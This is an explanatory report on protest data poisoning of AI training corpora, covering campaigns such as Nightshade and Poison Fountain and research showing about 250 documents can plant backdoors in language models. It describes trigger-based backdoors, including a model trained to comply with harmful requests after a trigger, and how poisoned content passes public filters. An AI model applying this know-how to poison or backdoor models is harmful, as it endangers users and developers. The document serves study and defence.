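# Can crowd-scale protest poisoning damage frontier AI models?

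## Protest poisoning and how training data is gathered

Developers train large AI models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it taken from the public web. Protest poisoning means publishing material meant to spoil AI models trained on it, as a protest or to protect one's work. The people who do it include illustrators, writers, owners of small websites and campaigners who want AI development to stop. They usually target frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which are trained on trillions of words of heavily filtered text. Can scattered volunteers damage the integrity of such a model, making it behave differently than it would with the data and training its developer intended?

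For a while the idea was mostly a joke. When Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit for access to its posts, people joked that training on them would make Google's AI dumber. 404 Media recalled the joke in 2024, after a Google search answer presented an old Reddit gag as cooking advice.

Two developments since then have made people take it more seriously. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at partner institutions reported that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a behaviour in a language model, and that the size of a dataset alone gives no protection. Nolan (2025), covering the result for *Fortune*, concluded that bigger does not always mean safer. From January 2026, organised campaigns appeared one after another, some with tens of thousands of followers. By August, TechRadar was describing them as a movement in *The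 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

The grievances behind protest poisoning include artists' objections to models that copy their styles without consent and site owners' complaints about cost. Tori Noble, writing at Techdirt, defends automated collection of web pages because journalists and archives also depend on it, but concedes that AI bots can slow a website down or knock it offline, and that some sites cannot afford to upgrade. Damiano Spina, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Melbourne, says in RMIT's *Growing tensions between AI and the World Wide Web* that AI systems can raise a site's server costs without adding to its revenue. In an essay that Stuff republished as *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), Claire Tanner of Monash University places poisoning in the history of sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt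 in the sugar bowls.

### The campaigns

Nightshade, the oldest of the campaigns considered here, works on images. The SAND Lab at the University of Chicago makes it and a sister tool, Glaze, whose website is titled *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. MIT Technology Review covered Nightshade in October 2023 in *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. The tool changes a picture too slightly for people to notice, but a model trained on the picture learns the features of something else. Ben Zhao, who leads the work, gave Communications of the ACM the example of a model that learns from altered cat pictures and then draws a dog when someone asks for a cat. Zhao says the aim is to deter companies from training on unlicensed pictures by making it too risky.

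The University of Cambridge put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million when it announced research into the tools' weaknesses. That figure counts copies of the software, so it gives little idea of how many altered pictures are online.

Poison Fountain is the most openly hostile of the campaigns. It launched in January 2026 and, according to a Futurism article based on a report in *The Register*, calls on website owners to feed poisoned data to AI companies' web crawlers. The data is computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. The project's makers are anonymous. *The Register*'s source, who is one of them, said they work for major US AI companies, but this has not been independently confirmed. The project's website says they agree with the British computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and adds that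 "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The source also told *The Register* that nobody can now stop the technology from spreading and that what remains is weapons.

Reports on the Reddit groups are confusing, partly because there are at least two groups and partly because journalists have got a name wrong. AdNews, in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), calls the main one "r/poison" and gives it 46,000 followers in August 2026. But the Reddit spokesperson in the same article calls it r/poisonai, as does the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in its AI incident log. Tom's Guide, in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, writes r/poisonAI and gives 45,000 subscribers. All of these sources link the group to the same false answer about Trump, and AdNews and Tom's Guide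 both say it was created in January 2026, so this is almost certainly one group of about 45,000 people. The number who post anything is unknown.

Members of r/poisonAI write invented news stories, many of them absurd, in the hope that AI systems will repeat them as fact. Tom's Guide says the group aims to show how readily the models present false material as true. Reddit has taken no action against the group because, a spokesperson said, it is "clearly satire".

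The second group, r/PoisonFountain, is associated with the Poison Fountain project. A blog post that speckx shared under the title *Growing Public Resistance to AI and Efforts to Poison Training Data* attributes it to people who claim to be worried AI industry insiders, and says its only goal is to get as many people as possible to feed junk to the crawlers. The post gives no membership figure. The 45,000 figure should not be counted towards Poison Fountain, which has different aims and material.

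Two further projects use typography. ShieldFont is a free, open-source web font from the Copenhagen type foundry Playtype and from Isaque Seneda and Gabriel Abrucio, who run the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio. The page's source code contains altered wording, but the font displays the original, so a human visitor reads the proper sentence while a program that copies the code gets a subtly wrong one. This could work because, according to TechSpot, most mass scrapers copy the raw code without rendering the page.

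Most coverage dates from the summer of 2026, beginning on 30 July with Foley's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* (2026). Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* cites *Fast Company* and puts the project's launch in October 2025; perhaps the project began then and the font was released in July. In a white paper quoted in Ars Technica's *The web's newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026), the designers offer publishers "a practical opt-out from unauthorized AI training" and promise to disrupt what a scraper collects if its operator ignores that choice. Design Compass's *Shield Font, a typeface against AI scraping* (2026) similarly describes the target as the free use of web content for training, not AI itself.

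The press began covering Sans AI, a font from RMIT's School of Media and Communication, in the first days of December 2026. Foley (2026), in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*, describes text that looks like the typewriter face Courier but turns to nonsense when a scraper copies it. Mironov (2026), in the Russian report *Университет Мельбурна создал невидимый нейросетями шрифт*, writes that the font is intended for journalists, authors, screenwriters, students and teachers, and that the project does not oppose AI as such.

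Early users were unimpressed. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, found a browser extension with three modes, two of which use no font and just scramble the characters the user types. *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a post on The Inclusive Lens, a blog whose author relies on a screen reader, describes a test of a sample document. Neither the screen reader nor plain text extraction found any text in it. But when the author gave the file to Claude, the model processed the page as an image and read all nine paragraphs in seconds. That was one document and one model, and a company collecting billions of pages may not want to pay for image reading on each of them. Still, the protection lasts only as long as the scraper's operator doesn't choose to process the pages as images.

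### From a web page to a model

Suppose a volunteer's website carries a programming tutorial with a bug planted in the code. A crawler, which is a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, requests the page and stores its HTML. The crawler's operator may be an AI developer or an organisation whose collections AI developers reuse. During curation, the developer's software extracts the main text from the HTML, filters out low-quality pages, removes duplicates and sometimes rewrites what is left. Much of the web never gets past this stage. If the tutorial does, it joins the training corpus, the filtered text or images that the developer uses to train the model.

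Software then splits the tutorial into tokens, the units of text a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model works through the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the average error. So when the model reaches the planted bug, training makes it very slightly more likely to predict that bug in similar code. The calculation doesn't check whether code runs or a sentence is true, and poisoners rely on this because it means the model learns to predict whatever is in the corpus.

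Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant. Post-training, which turns it into an assistant or agent, uses much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as good example answers to questions, people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and tasks whose results a computer can check. Erickson (2025) notes in *What Is AI Poisoning?*, an explainer from the software company Oracle, that poison can also get in during post-training. For protesters who publish on the open web, though, pretraining is the main way in, because it uses web pages in bulk. The tutorial's bug then has to survive post-training, in which the model may see a great many examples of working code.

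It usually takes months to go from a crawl to a finished model. Many chatbots and search engines also use retrieval, which can look very similar to training but fetches web pages at the moment of answering and doesn't change the model. Timing gives a rough way to tell the two apart. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The Reddit post behind the claim gave 7 June as the date of death, and the OECD log listed the case by 25 June. Less than three weeks is too short for a post to pass through curation, pretraining and post-training into a product, so retrieval is by far the likelier explanation, although the log's automatic summary refers to poisoned training data.

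### Poison count and poison share

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in a model's training corpus. The poison share is the fraction of the corpus that they make up, measured in documents or in tokens. If *N* poisoned documents average *L* tokens each, and the whole corpus has *T* tokens, the share in tokens is *N* × *L* / *T*.

As training corpora grow, a fixed number of poisoned pages makes up a smaller share of the text. If a campaign gets 1,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each into a corpus, it has added a million tokens. That is one token in 100,000 in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, but one in 10 million in a corpus of 10 trillion. The campaign would need 100,000 pages to reach the same share in the larger corpus. If damage depends on the share, developers of frontier models dilute the poison by collecting more text, and a protest has to grow as fast as the corpora do. If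 damage depends on the number of pages, the same 1,000 pages are about as dangerous to the largest model as to a small one. The October 2025 finding drew attention because it suggested that damage depends on the number.

Both terms refer to the corpus after curation, while a campaign's own numbers refer to what its members publish. Inclusion probability, the chance that a piece of planted content ends up in the training corpus, connects the two. With purely illustrative probabilities, if members publish 50,000 items and each has a 2 per cent chance of inclusion, the expected poison count is 1,000; if each has a one in 10,000 chance, it is 5. A figure such as 46,000 followers or nine million downloads is therefore not enough on its own to establish how much poison reaches the corpus.

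### Three kinds of damage

"Damage" can mean several things, and we may learn little about one kind from a result about another. *What is AI data poisoning?*, an explainer from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists lower accuracy, biased outputs and hidden entry points, and researchers make similar distinctions.

General degradation is a loss of quality on ordinary inputs, with no trigger needed. For example, a coding assistant might start making more mistakes on whatever the user asks it to write. Developers would normally notice, because they run standard tests on a new model and compare it with the last one.

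Belief manipulation makes a model favour a particular claim, product or meaning on ordinary inputs. For example, a chatbot might recommend the same mediocre brand of hiking boots to everyone who asks about boots, but otherwise work as well as before. Standard tests would probably miss this, because few of them ask about boots. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that what the Reddit groups do is functionally similar to what brands do when they try to influence AI answers, and that depending on one's perspective it "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign." Ford also thinks it takes fairly little material to shift an AI system's answers on a given topic. That is plausible for obscure topics, where a few invented pages may make up most of the training data about them, but much less plausible for famous ones.

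A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, string or feature. For example, a customer-service bot might answer thousands of people politely but produce gibberish for anyone whose message contains one odd phrase. Ordinary testing will not reveal this unless the tester happens to use the phrase. A backdoor also doesn't have to outweigh honest text on the same subject, because almost nobody else writes the trigger.

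Poison Fountain's makers want general degradation, with models writing worse code for everyone. Members of the r/poisonAI group attempt belief manipulation by spreading individual false stories, though some would presumably welcome a broader effect. Nightshade is also belief manipulation, since it attacks the meaning of a word such as "cat", but Zhao's larger goal of deterring companies from using unlicensed pictures depends on corrupting enough words. ShieldFont is harder to classify. Its altered sentences promote no particular claim, so any harm they did would be general degradation, but its designers mostly want people to be able to refuse. Sans AI barely belongs on the list, because its scrambled characters contain hardly anything for a model to learn, and its main effect is to keep a text out of the corpus.

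Judging by what their makers have said, none of the five plants a backdoor. The October 2025 experiment did, using a few hundred documents to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger. That is a much narrower effect than making a model worse at code in general or teaching it a false claim that someone has died.

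## Four views of what protest poisoning can do

People who argue about protest poisoning often want different things from it. A campaigner who hopes to ruin a model and an illustrator who hopes for a licence fee may publish the same kind of material, and a finding that rules out the campaigner's goal may not rule out the illustrator's. Four views are common. Campaigners think volunteers can damage frontier models. Sceptics think developers will remove the material, or notice the harm and undo it. Cost-raisers, who include the makers of Nightshade, want to make unlicensed data more expensive than licensed data, which doesn't require breaking any model. Security researchers worry less about the protesters than about someone who secretly exploits the same vulnerability.

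People in the protest movement disagree too. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 anti-AI, pro-AI and general Reddit communities. They read the threads with testable claims about tools that feed generated text or code to crawlers. In 11 threads, someone maintained that the output gets past the filters on training data, and in 16 threads, people expected the filters to remove it. Even in the anti-AI communities, nearly half of the threads announcing a new tool contained some scepticism about it.

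### Campaigners: a few documents and many hands

The campaigners argue that AI companies need text and code from the public web, that a small amount of bad data can spoil a model, and that anyone with a website can supply some. They conclude that enough people acting together can do serious harm.

Poison Fountain's makers say they want to cause that harm. Futurism quotes the project's insider saying that poisoning attacks "compromise the cognitive integrity of the model". The makers also think regulation alone isn't enough. SC Media notes in *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* that they rely on published research for their claim about small amounts of poisoned data.

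Campaigners who say that poisoning is easy can quote a leading AI company and a government body in support. Anthropic ran the October 2025 experiment with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and as few as 250 documents planted a backdoor in every model they tested. The AI Security Institute wrote in its summary that "almost anyone can create this content", and Anthropic warns that anyone can publish something that might end up in a model's training data.

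They also find the numbers encouraging. If one in a hundred of the roughly 45,000 people who follow r/poisonAI got a single document into a training corpus, that would make 450 documents, well over the experiment's 250. But all the poisoned documents in the experiment taught a model the same thing, while 450 invented stories on 450 subjects would give it one example of each. To get anything like the experiment's effect, the volunteers would have to agree on what to teach.

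Some campaigners would settle for a temporary effect. In a January 2026 Hacker News thread about *Poison Fountain*, one commenter thought that people must either stop AI or eventually die from it, so every month in which AI is worse is another month in which to stop it. On that view, poison that sets developers back by three months is worthwhile even if they then recover completely. Another commenter wanted the public to lose trust in AI answers as soon as possible. That would take less poison than ruining a model, since a few embarrassing failures might be enough. TechRadar describes a similar aim of making models so frustrating that people stop relying on them.

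The obvious moral objection is that a worse model mostly hurts its users. TechRadar's headline refers to "a huge risk of collateral damage", and a Hacker News commenter asked what happens if someone takes medical advice from a poisoned model and dies. Someone replied that taking medical advice from a chatbot is already unsafe, but poisoning would make it more so. Still, a campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone will probably accept that risk.

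One commenter also pointed out that the experiment the campaigners cite differs from what they want to do. The experiment had one specific, measurable objective, while Poison Fountain's makers offer many kinds of faulty code and text and hope that models get worse in general. For the campaigners to be right about frontier models, a small number of documents would have to be enough to cause this broader damage too, and in models much larger than the biggest one in the experiment, which had 13 billion parameters. The headline of Nolan (2025), *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, assumes that the result holds for these larger models.

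There is also less evidence of "many hands" than the follower counts suggest. Zhang and colleagues studied r/PoisonFountain, the project's own subreddit, and found that the developer had written 53.6 per cent of the 291 posts with a known author and 22.9 per cent of the 3,182 comments. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5 per cent of threads and scepticism in 16.3 per cent. They conclude that this kind of poisoning depends on a few developers who maintain a shared service, while most other participants promote, discuss or question it. Reddit posts are an imperfect measure of participation, since a site owner could join in without ever posting, and one busy website can serve more poison than many enthusiasts combined. The subreddit does show that the campaign relies heavily on one person's continued effort.

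Poisoning also interests only a minority of protesters. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 posts about anti-AI tools and actions, of which only 151, or 4.6 per cent, concerned data poisoning as they define it. Their definition leaves out most posts about Nightshade because the tool alters images, and posts about altering images were far more common.

### Sceptics: developers can filter, test and retrain

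The most detailed sceptical arguments come from anonymous programmers in atomic128's thread. Their claims about what happens inside AI companies are hearsay, but much of their reasoning doesn't depend on those claims.

One commenter wrote that "Data Quality" is usually a huge division with a big budget. According to this commenter, the large developers do more than throw out junk. They run tests to find which additional data improves a model most, and they train small proxy models to predict whether a given batch will help. If that is right, faulty code that makes models measurably worse should also make the proxy model's predictions worse, and the developer will leave it out. Faulty code that makes no measurable difference may get in, but it won't do what the campaigners wanted. This is a good argument against the idea that poisoning can degrade a model generally, but a much weaker one against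 the idea that it can plant a backdoor or a single false belief, which tests of overall quality can easily miss.

Other commenters argued that Poison Fountain has to publish its poison to recruit thousands of volunteers, so developers can study it as easily as the volunteers can. One joked that AI companies would be grateful for the free help with improving their data cleaning. Another warned that website owners who pass on whatever a stranger's server sends may end up hosting something much worse than buggy code. Few careful site owners would agree to that, which also affects how many volunteers the campaign can expect.

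A defender of the project answered by posting a sample and asking whether anyone could find the errors at a glance, without looking anything up. Someone else promptly listed several. An attentive expert can find the mistakes, but a developer has to do it automatically for billions of documents, and the usual automatic filters don't check whether a program does what it should. Zhang and colleagues put Poison Fountain's code through a public filtering system, and it passed almost as often as real code from GitHub. They didn't test any company's private system, so sceptics can still hope that private filters are much better, but the evidence from public filters is against them.

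If the poison gets through anyway, sceptics expect developers to notice and go back to an earlier version of the data, as people routinely do with databases. Restoring an old copy of a dataset is easy, but repeating the pretraining that used the bad copy is expensive and can take months for a frontier model. The developer would also need to know which data to remove. They could tell from a drop in coding scores that something went wrong, but not whether the cause was poison, a programming mistake or a poor choice of training settings.

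One commenter in the thread claimed that most recent gains come from post-training, so the state of the web matters less than it used to. Another, more sympathetic to poisoning, replied that developers still have to retrain on recent data if they want a model to know about recent things, and that this is where poisoning gets interesting. If so, the newest training data is the exposed part, and developers have had the least time to check it.

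Marcin Wilkowski, who writes a Polish blog on digital humanities, is also sceptical, for a different reason. Wilkowski seems to have some sympathy with the protesters' complaints but doubts that their methods count as resistance. Wilkowski (2026) argues in *AI poisoning* that an effective attack would have to be universal, making AI stop being useful for at least some of its most critical applications. Tools such as Glaze protect one artist's pictures at a time, and only if the artist has heard of them. The artist also has to choose a protection first, and anyone who wants to copy the style can then keep trying ways round it. Wilkowski cites research from 2025 which found that such tools give artists a false sense of security. Glaze's makers do respond to new attacks, and version 2.1 includes changes to resist one, but an update can't protect a picture that someone has already downloaded.

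Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts in the pro-AI communities that criticised image-altering tools, poisoning or crawler traps. Six questioned whether the tools work, two said that artists are free to use them, and none objected to them in principle.

Sceptics find little support in the AI companies' public statements. Anthropic describes poisoning through web content as posing "significant risks to AI security", which suggests it doesn't believe that filtering has solved the problem. But Anthropic was writing about backdoors, and a company could think that backdoors are dangerous and that a flood of buggy code is only a nuisance.

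### Cost-raisers: make scraping dearer than licensing

Ben Zhao told Marketplace (2024) that Nightshade's goal "is to raise the price for unauthorized training on scraped data". In a statement that MediaNama (2024) quoted, the team said they aren't trying to break models. They want companies that use unlicensed pictures to pay more, and hope that licensing pictures from the people who made them will then become a viable alternative. In The Week's *Nightshade*, Zhao compares the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

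The Nightshade team chose this approach because requests to opt out hadn't worked, and poisoning doesn't depend on the trainer's cooperation. Artists can put their names on opt-out lists, but the team points out that model trainers have disregarded such lists before. Outsiders can't verify whether a company has respected a list, or identify with much confidence the companies that haven't.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains how poisoning is supposed to put pressure on a developer. Artists don't know which sites a company will scrape, or when, so most poisoned pictures may never reach a model, but that matters less if a small number is enough to damage it. The developer doesn't know which pictures are poisoned, so it has to check all of them, and any detection method has to work quickly on billions of items. This burden falls on everyone who scrapes without asking, and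 a developer can avoid it by buying pictures from the artists.

We can write the developer's choice as a comparison. Let *c* be the cost of collecting an item, *d* the cost of checking it, *q* the chance that it is poison that the check misses, and *H* the harm such an item does, in money. If a licence costs *L* per item, the developer should prefer to buy when

*c* + *d* + *q* × *H* > *L*.

Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that a developer wants a billion pictures, that checking each one takes a second of processor time, and that a processor-hour costs $2. Checking them all would take about 278,000 hours and cost about $560,000, while licences at 10 cents a picture would cost $100 million. The checking cost is less than one per cent of the licence bill, so it wouldn't persuade anyone to pay for licences. Nearly all the pressure would have to come from *q* × *H*, the expected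 harm from poison that gets through. That would have to be about $99 million, for example a one-in-five chance of losing about half a billion dollars.

The cost-raisers' argument therefore depends on the other dispute more than it seems to. Poisoning can deter developers without breaking a model, but only if they think a broken model is a real possibility. If developers become convinced that they can catch nearly all the poison, *q* falls towards zero and so does the deterrent.

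*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoning as one of three ways people can influence companies whose technologies depend on data the public produces, often for free. People can also withhold or delete their data, which the paper calls a data strike, or give it to a competitor whose practices they prefer. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports that some fan fiction writers have already taken their stories offline, and that others have written sexually explicit ones as poison.

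Vincent and colleagues rate poisoning as the tactic by which a small group can have a huge effect. A small data strike does little because the returns to data diminish, so a developer with a great deal of it is hardly affected by losing one per cent. But they note that poisoning takes more time and skill than the alternatives and may be illegal in some places. It is also inherently deceptive, and can hurt people who rely on the system, for example for medical decisions. Poisoners face a constant arms race with the company's data scientists, who may find a defence at any moment. If the company detects and deletes the poisoned data, the poisoning "reduces to a data strike".

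This last remark contains the best objection to the cost-raisers. A developer who detects poisoned pictures, or merely suspects some, can drop them. Licensing clean pictures would also avoid the poison, but doing without is usually cheaper. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that even publishers, who are much stronger than individual artists, may have little bargaining power if the industry can forgo licensing.

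Shan and colleagues reply that poison is still useful when a developer detects it. The developer won't train on a picture it believes is poisoned, so the poison works as a "do not train" label that the company has a selfish reason to obey. This gives artists who never wanted to be in the corpus what opt-out lists failed to deliver, but it doesn't help those who wanted to be paid, although the makers said they hoped for licensing.

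That hope depends on the missing pictures being hard to replace, which is more plausible for a single subject than for a whole corpus. Shan and colleagues observe that an image model may learn from billions of pictures and yet see rather few of any particular subject. If everyone who draws a certain kind of thing withheld or poisoned their pictures, a developer might notice the loss. That would take organisation, and *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* warns that collective action over data will be no easier to organise than the labour movement was, which took decades. *Data Leverage* mentions an existing proposal for "data unions" that would negotiate with technology companies for their members, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for this kind of bargaining. In such negotiations,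 the threat of poisoning would work somewhat like a union's threat to strike, and would be most useful if nobody had to carry it out.

If poisoning makes data cleaning more expensive, the richest companies can afford it most easily, and a Hacker News commenter suspected that this would strengthen the present oligopoly. Another wondered whether industry insiders with shares in their employers would mind. Cost-raisers could answer that smaller developers might license smaller collections, but the extra cost may not fall hardest on the companies the artists are angriest with.

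Poison Fountain doesn't fit this view well. One commenter took it for a kind of copy protection, under which companies that pay get real data and companies that steal get poison. Another replied that the project's site doesn't read that way. Its makers offer no licence and set no price, and they would still want to damage a developer's models if it had paid every author on the web.

### Security researchers: the quieter attacker

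Security researchers looking at the same facts worry about attackers with narrower aims, such as making a model leak a company's documents or recommend a particular product. Protesters need publicity to attract recruits, and most want a broad effect, but these attackers need neither publicity nor a broad effect. Anthropic's example of the danger is a model that reveals sensitive data whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. An attacker with that aim might need only a few hundred documents and no followers.

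The protests are then a fairly easy test of AI companies' defenses, because they are public. Poison Fountain has a name, a website and a subreddit, and its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, so a company that wants to block it knows where to start. Zhang and colleagues list three sites whose generated pages were captured by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI companies draw on. Because Reddit users had publicly named all three, they recommend that AI companies use such disclosures as a warning signal. Nobody will publicly name a covert attacker's sites. If companies can't keep out advertised poison, they should expect to do worse against covert poison, and even complete success against the advertised kind would be little evidence that they could block the covert kind.

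Zhang and colleagues also ran three attacks from the research literature through the same kinds of filter. The poisoned documents passed at nearly the same rate as their clean versions; the rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points in either direction. The researchers want AI companies to start checking whether content is correct or where it comes from, because checking how a document looks can't establish either.

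People with commercial motives are already trying to steer AI systems. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, found that companies selling peptides had spammed a subreddit for "biohackers", people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence what chatbots and search engines recommend. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier described a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page full of lies about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the lies within 24 hours, and Schneier concluded that such systems are "not trustworthy, and yet they are going to be widely trusted". Despite the article's title, a delay of one day suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page from the web rather than learning from it in training, and the peptide companies' spam quite possibly works the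 same way. Both cases are good evidence that people will try to steer AI systems for gain or amusement, but poor evidence that anyone can change a frontier model through its training.

The security researchers' view assumes less than the campaigners' does. It requires that a small number of documents be enough for a narrow effect, which the 2025 experiment tested, and that some of those documents reach the corpus of a larger model. It doesn't require models to get worse in general. But a successful backdoor would go unnoticed until someone used it, so we would expect no known victims whether nobody had tried or somebody had succeeded.

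### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether damage depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The campaigners' case depends on it being the number, while sceptics who call the web too big to poison assume it is the share. The answer may differ by type of damage. If a fixed number of documents can plant a backdoor but general degradation requires a fixed share, the security researchers are right to worry, but the experiment the campaigners cite doesn't show that they can degrade a model's general performance.

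The views also differ on how much protest material gets into a corpus. If filters remove nearly all of it, Poison Fountain has failed, but an artist who only wanted to keep a picture out of the corpus has succeeded, provided that the filters removed the picture because it was poisoned. Outsiders can test public filters and search public datasets, but the companies whose filters matter most don't publish them.

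Whether the effects last depends on two things. Poison has to survive post-training to affect the model that people use. It also has to survive the developer's response, since a company that finds a problem in one model can clean the data for the next. Sceptics tend to conflate the two. A campaigner who only wants to gain time needs the poison to survive post-training but can accept the developer cleaning the data afterwards, while an artist hoping for licence fees needs the threat to remain credible for years.

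The four camps also disagree about whether anyone has seen an effect yet, and what it would mean if nobody had. AdNews wrote in August 2026 that poison groups are "lobotomising" AI systems, and gave one wrong search summary as its example. Zhang and colleagues trained no model on the material they collected, so they can't tell whether it would do any harm. A sceptic would count the lack of a visibly damaged frontier model as evidence that poisoning has little effect. A campaigner can reply that the organised campaigns began only in January 2026 and that models take months to build. Cost-raisers would look instead at whether developers have started to buy training data they used to take for free.

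## Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

Before October 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually poisoned the same share of it, such as 0.1 per cent, for models of every size. That made large models look safe. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 10 billion tokens, or ten million pages of 1,000 tokens each, and few protests could get that much into one corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead kept the number of poisoned documents constant as the corpus grew, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the October 2025 paper that the campaigners cite.

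Its main finding, that the number matters, is convincing for backdoors, the kind of damage it tested. Work from 2026 on general degradation suggests that the share matters instead. Both can be right, because very little clean text counteracts a backdoor, while nearly all of it counteracts general degradation.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for making the best use of a given amount of computing, so the training corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. Because corpus size grew with model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half (as little as 6 billion tokens) and double the usual amount of text.

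That gave eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the corpus at random positions. They trained every version three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all. Every poisoned document was designed to make the model write gibberish after a particular trigger. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code shows up reliably only after further training, according to Anthropic.

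To measure success, they had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, the error described earlier. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a pick from 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for normal text and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly deteriorated by that point.

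With 100 documents the attack failed at every model size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The effect didn't weaken even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. In Anthropic's chart of the runs with 250 documents, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor, with a rise of about 240, against 400 or more for the two largest.

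The timing of the poisoning's effect is perhaps better evidence than the final scores. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the poisoning had almost no effect during the first half of training. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models then began to produce gibberish after somewhere over 100 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after roughly 150 to 250. Doubling or halving the smaller models' clean text didn't change that number much. It looks as if a model needs a certain number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text in between hardly matters. The timing also suggests that 100 documents may have been only just too few for the larger models, so 250 is probably not the exact minimum.

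The largest corpus in the experiment, at 260 billion tokens, was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Growing from there to 10 trillion tokens would be a similar increase, by a factor of 38. The trend could well stay flat over that range too, but this is an extrapolation, and Anthropic says it remains unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow.

### Other backdoors, other numbers

Because gibberish is easy to teach, Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, in which the model had to switch from English to German after the trigger. They took a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, that had been saved halfway through its training. They then continued the training with poison making up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the new text. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share of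 the text.

The one exception was that the number of poisoned examples needed depended a good deal on how densely they were packed into batches, the groups of examples that a model processes together before each adjustment of its parameters. When the researchers put a lot of poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments involving poison, so dense batches use more examples than necessary. In a further test, they fed batches made entirely of poison to copies saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. Four batches were enough each time, however much clean text the model had already read. But a Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned examples.

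The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where a language-switching backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time over the same range of clean data. Their fitted formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo implies that a hundred times as much clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. They warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the figure is only a rough guide.

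Training settings mattered far more. The learning rate controls how large each adjustment to the model is. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. A volunteer cannot know which settings a developer will use.

*SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to a more practical behaviour, a hidden backdoor in an AI agent's tool use, with 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where 750 made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but it took more than ten times as many as in the GPT-3.5 test. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so these runs are weaker evidence about heavy dilution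 than the pretraining experiment.

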